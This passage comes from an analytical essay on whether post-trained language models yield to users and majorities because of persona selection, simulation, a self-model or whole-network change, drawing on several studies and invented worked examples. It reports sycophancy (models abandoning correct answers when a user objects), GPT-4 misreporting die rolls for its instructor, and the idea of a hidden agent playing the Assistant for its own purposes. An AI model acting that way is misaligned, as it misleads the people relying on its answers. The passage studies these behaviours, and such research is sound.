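Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe several alternatives. In the most alarming one, the network is an alien agent, nicknamed a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. Between these is a router, a simple mechanism that picks which character speaks. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a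 liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who therefore isn't lying.

A router could also produce yielding without any character changing its mind. A firm character might answer the question, and a deferential one might take over when the user objects. It would then be a mistake to describe the assistant as having a single temperament, because the yielding would come from the switch between characters.

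### A self-model, or a changed network

Another view gives the assistant a special status among characters. A model playing President Kennedy can't telephone his wife, and it keeps running into Python errors that he would never have seen. If it plays an AI that answers users and runs code, it actually has users to answer and code to run. The assistant is therefore a better self-model, meaning a more accurate description of what the system is and can do, and training on tasks with real feedback should favor accurate self-models over arbitrary roles.

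The self-model view leaves much of the character open, because training on tasks such as coding doesn't contradict traits such as a taste for puns. Yielding is partly a matter of manners and partly a matter of fact. How politely a model disagrees is arbitrary, but an accurate self-model includes how often it is right. The view therefore predicts that the assistant should give way when it is probably wrong and hold firm when it is probably right, and that this pattern should strengthen after training with checkable results. It doesn't predict a particular rate of yielding.

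A different objection is that post-training changes the network as a whole. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, accepts persona selection as roughly true of today's models but calls it incomplete. It compares the patterns in a base model to traders betting on the next word. In this analogy, post-training moves money to the traders who predict the assistant and away from the others, so the model gets worse at writing anyone else. The essay also argues that some mechanisms of long reasoning, such as generating a second answer and comparing it with the first, have nothing to do with personas.

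There is some evidence that post-trained models lose other characters. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models predict human Reddit text considerably worse than base models of the same size, in every family it compares. It also argues that tuning weakens or removes negative human traits. If that is right, a post-trained model's bullies and cowards will be milder than the base model's. But poor prediction doesn't prove that a character is missing, because post-training also makes models more confident, and an overconfident model scores worse even if it can still imitate everyone.

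### From characters to yielding rates

If a base model is unsure which character is speaking, its yielding rate is an average over the possible characters:

yielding rate = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + …

Here y is how often a character yields, and w is the weight the model gives that character. The weights add to 1. An invented model might have three characters: an expert who yields 5 percent of the time, an ordinary person who yields 30 percent and a deferential clerk who yields 80 percent. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the model yields 32.5 percent of the time, close to the human norm for conformity.

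If post-training only changes how much weight each character gets, the assistant's rate of yielding is an average of the characters' rates and must fall between the lowest and highest, 5 and 80 percent. Marks and colleagues consider pure reweighting somewhat too strong a claim for the evidence, and in their account post-training can also refine the selected character. The range argument applies to every character the model can play, while an experiment tests only a few.

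The average has a second consequence, which could distinguish a mixture of characters from one wavering character. Suppose the invented model faces twelve critical trials in one conversation, as Asch's students did, and stays in whichever character it starts with. In 17 percent of conversations it would never give in, and in nearly all of those it would be playing the expert. A single character who yields 32.5 percent of the time would get through all twelve trials without giving in in under 1 percent of conversations. Soffer and colleagues, like Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, started a new conversation for each trial, so their results can't show whether a model keeps to one character throughout a conversation. A longer test would need to account for the possibility that a model that has agreed once may agree again just to continue the pattern.

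The table gives the predictions that seem to follow from each account.

| Account | Is the assistant inside the persona range? | What does a persona prompt do? | What does post-training shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Yes, if the range is wide enough | Moves yielding freely | Unspecified |
| Persona selection | Usually | Moves yielding, though some of the Assistant may remain | Mainly the assistant |
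| Self-model | Not necessarily | Has less effect where the role conflicts with reality | Mainly the assistant |
| Whole-network change | No clear prediction | Has less effect than in the base model | Every persona |

### Post-training can select what text already contained

People often ask whether an assistant yields because of post-training or because it imitates human text. The two explanations can both be true. In the simplest version of persona selection, each training example changes a character's weight according to Bayes' rule:

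new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the character would give the training answer

If the invented model trains on one example in which the assistant gives in, the clerk gains weight and the expert loses it, because the clerk would give in 80 percent of the time and the expert 5 percent. The model's overall yielding rate rises from 32.5 to 53 percent. A second such example raises it to 67 percent, and further examples bring it closer to 80 percent but never above it. Real training makes many small adjustments and doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the calculation shows how both explanations can hold, since post-training caused the entire increase by giving more weight to a character whose deferential behavior the model had learned entirely from text.

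Some of the evidence from inside models fits simulator accounts. Chen and colleagues found that post-training strengthens attention heads the base model already had. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes post-training as adjusting the strength of traits formed in pretraining, and finds that most of the weakening happens during preference training. Lu and colleagues likewise trace the assistant axis mainly to helpful human characters in the base model.

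But post-training may do more than select a character the base model can already simulate. Marks and colleagues cite comparisons in which a small share of a post-trained model's features, under 1 percent in one case, had no counterpart in the base model. Some of these features concern refusal and responses to false information, which conformity and obedience experiments test, so even a small share could matter a lot in those experiments.

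When a behavior first appears also doesn't show whether post-training created it. Yao and colleagues measured a habit of dropping correct answers that emerged with post-training, but a base model might also give in if the text described a servile speaker. Researchers could test this by prompting the base model with a range of deferential characters and repeating the objection. If none of them gave up firmly held answers as often as the assistant does, post-training probably built something new.

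### An account that fits every rate

A simulator account that picks the character after the result is known can fit any conformity rate, so it doesn't explain any of them. An assistant that never conforms could be described as playing a confident expert, one that conforms on 37 percent of trials as playing an ordinary person, and one that conforms on 95 percent as playing a servile clerk.

This flexibility limits how much support an account can gain from a result. Suppose one account treats every yielding rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and another predicts a rate between 10 and 30 percent, with every rate in that range equally likely. A measured rate of 20 percent would favor the second account by a factor of five, because all its probability is on a fifth of the full range. A measured rate of 60 percent would show that the second account is wrong, whereas no rate could rule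 out the first.

Persona selection also has other ways to explain results that seem to conflict with it. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then reversed itself again, although no one had pressured it. Their best guess is that the network failed to play a coherent character, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if any odd reversal can be explained as a badly played character, no reversal can be evidence against persona selection.

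The remedy is to describe the character before measuring how readily it yields. Judges who hadn't seen the results could read a model's ordinary conversations, write down what sort of person the assistant resembles, and predict how it would respond to a wrong majority, a harmful order and an objecting user. If their predictions were better than a guess based on the model's size and accuracy, the idea of a character would have some predictive value.

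### The assistant's change minus its personas' change

The accounts disagree most clearly about what post-training shifts. The natural comparison is:

difference of changes = (assistant's rate after − assistant's rate before) − average of (persona's rate after − persona's rate before)

"Before" refers to the base model and "after" to the post-trained model. The base model isn't yet an assistant, so its starting rate comes from a conversation that labels the speakers "User" and "Assistant" without describing them. The persona conditions add a description to the same conversation.

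Here are two invented cases with the same starting rates.

| | Before (%) | After, if only the assistant shifts (%) | After, if everyone shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Stubborn persona | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Ordinary persona | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Agreeable persona | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Assistant's position score | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Difference of changes (points) | | 30 | 0 |

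The assistant's rate rises from 20 to 50 percent in both cases, so testing the assistant alone can't tell them apart.

If only the assistant shifts, the most natural explanation is persona selection, in which post-training moved the Assistant from near the stubborn character to near the agreeable one and left the other characters unchanged. This result would count against the view that post-training changes the whole network. The self-model view also predicts that the assistant changes separately, but with the increase in yielding mainly on questions where it is likely to be wrong.

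If every character shifts by 30 points, the result is what the whole-network view predicts, but not what the simplest form of persona selection predicts. Defenders of persona selection could still explain the shift in two ways. Marks and colleagues allow for persona leakage, in which the Assistant's traits spread into other text the model writes. A chat persona may also be the Assistant playing a role, as the work by Danilov and colleagues suggests. The shift is harder to explain on the simulator account, because it holds that the network should have no leaning of its own.

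Adding characters from third-person stories would test the costume explanation. If chat personas shift with the assistant but story characters don't, the personas are probably inheriting the change from the assistant. If story characters shift by the same amount, the change is more likely to be in the network as a whole, or the leakage is so complete that the two explanations hardly differ.

Percentages can mislead in this comparison. If the assistant's rate of yielding rises from 20 to 50 percent, its odds of yielding quadruple. Quadrupling the odds for a persona that starts at 90 percent raises its rate to only about 97 percent. The assistant would appear to have moved 23 points further, even though training affected both equally. Comparing log odds avoids the problem, provided no rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent.

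A harder problem is that base models don't reliably follow instructions such as "You are a stubborn person". If a persona had little effect before post-training and a strong effect afterwards, its yielding rate would change because the model had become better at following the prompt. Before using each description, the researchers would have to check that it changes the base model's behavior in some way other than how often it yields.

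### The nearest measurements

The closest existing data come from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*. They tested 57 personal attributes, such as risk tolerance, in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and its post-trained version, and two pairs shared a base model. For each attribute, they measured how far changing its value, say from low to high risk tolerance, moved the model's log odds between the two possible answers to each question, before and after post-training.

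Post-training doesn't simply push every persona equally far toward the same answer. If it did, the push would cancel out when one persona is subtracted from another, and the attribute effects would keep their size. Instead, the effects after training were on average 0.76 to 4.96 times as large as before, depending on the model. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning amplified the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effects of gender shrank in all three tasks.

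It may come closer to multiplying them all by the same amount. When Zhou and colleagues allowed a separate multiplier for each attribute and task, predictions on new questions improved reliably in only two of the seven pairs. Even in OLMo-3, where the evidence was strongest, the typical error fell only from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds. A single multiplier also described preference training much better than supervised fine-tuning in the three model lines with data on both. The study didn't measure yielding and had no condition without a persona, so it can't supply the difference of changes. Its results do suggest that the invented case in which everyone shifts by the same amount is too simple.

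Sun and colleagues tested whether sycophancy is tied to one listener by post-training Gemma 2 base models on conversations in which the user was always labeled "John". The 9-billion-parameter version then gave up 55 percent of its correct answers when John challenged them, and 54 percent when users with five other names did. The 2-billion-parameter version's rate rose from 2 percent before training to 56 percent with John and 59 percent with the others, so the yielding it learned clearly wasn't specific to John. But the experiment changed only the listener's name and the speaker was always the assistant, so it can't show whether other characters also became more yielding.

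An experiment by Marks and colleagues gives better evidence of spread beyond the Assistant. They wrote a message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water supply, and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the user's sentence. It gave the coin result that led to the harmless task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually split about evenly. The Assistant's preference therefore affected text in which the Assistant wasn't speaking. It is unknown whether the Assistant's readiness to yield spreads in the same way.

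*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training models on stories about human characters can transfer those characters' traits to the Assistant. This supports persona selection, but it also means that the assistant and its personas aren't independent. A version of the experiment could train one copy of a model on stories about a character who resists a mistaken majority, and another copy on stories about a character who goes along with it. If the two assistants then differed in Asch's line task, that would be direct evidence that a character learned from fiction can change how an assistant responds to group pressure.

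### How the accounts fare

The assistant usually falls inside the persona range, as selection predicts. The clearest exception in a test of yielding is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which yielded less often on hard science questions without a persona than with any of nine demographic personas. The best defense of selection is that an expert persona might have yielded even less, but without a test, someone can always propose another persona to widen the range. Falling inside the range is also weak support for selection in particular, because a change that affects every character equally doesn't change the assistant's position score.

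Simulator accounts explain little about why assistants differ so much. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, the baseline sycophancy rate ranged from 12 to 100 percent, and an explicit persona lowered it for some models. A defender of persona selection can answer that different training recipes select different characters. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* reports a contrast that fits this answer, between two assistants built on the same Llama base model. But then the training recipe explains the sycophancy rate, and the character only describes the outcome.

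Findings on persona prompts only partly support the simulator account, which predicts that a model will move freely between characters. One sentence about group harmony made Llama 3.3 70B far more conformist in Bose's line task, and prompts that assign a suitable villain greatly increase harmful answers. But Qwen still identified itself as a language model when Lu and colleagues asked it to be an economist, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that it couldn't pretend to be the teacher in Zakazov and colleagues' shock experiment. The self-model view explains this resistance well. Persona selection can also explain it, if honesty about being an AI is one of the Assistant's traits. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart unless the resistance grew with training on real tasks but not with training on conversations about the model's identity.

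A more informative finding is that post-training made models conform less to a majority of peers but abandon more of their answers when the user objected. Neither a general increase in agreeableness nor a change that makes every character more compliant in every situation can explain both effects. The best explanation under persona selection is that post-training chose a character like a good receptionist, who ignores the opinions of strangers in the waiting room but changes a booking as soon as the customer complains. Such characters are common in text, and this one is also consistent with GPT-4's readiness to misreport die rolls for the person giving it instructions.

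An assistant character that is good at its job would not agree with a claim it knew was false. Yao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 adopted the user's wrong answer when the user gave it after the model had answered, even on the questions where the model had been most certain. Either a switch between characters or a general habit of following the latest message would produce this result, and the habit requires no character. Gupta and colleagues' finding that the OLMo 2 assistant nearly always repeated a fabricated earlier reply points toward the habit, since no user in that test was seeking agreement.

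The same result is the main difficulty for the self-model view, because a system with an accurate idea of its own reliability should defend the answers it is most sure of. A defender could point out that these models date from 2024 or earlier and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and that the recent assistants in Yang and colleagues' study rarely gave up well-established facts. This change is in the direction the view predicts. However, developers may have trained the newer models specifically not to give in, which would make them give in less often without improving the self-model. Stronger evidence for the view would be a model that was trained only on checkable tasks and became firmer only where it was right.

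The most distinctive evidence for persona selection comes from Blank and colleagues. Their OLMo 3 model picked up the habit of giving in from the model that had written many of its preferred answers, although hardly any of those answers involved an objecting user. Persona selection predicts this because it holds that training makes the Assistant resemble whoever would write the training answers, including in that writer's other habits. But a network can also absorb another network's habits from statistical traces in its writing, with no character involved. Giving the trained models personas would help distinguish these explanations. If even a persona written to be stubborn became more likely to give in by the same amount, the habit would have spread well beyond the Assistant.
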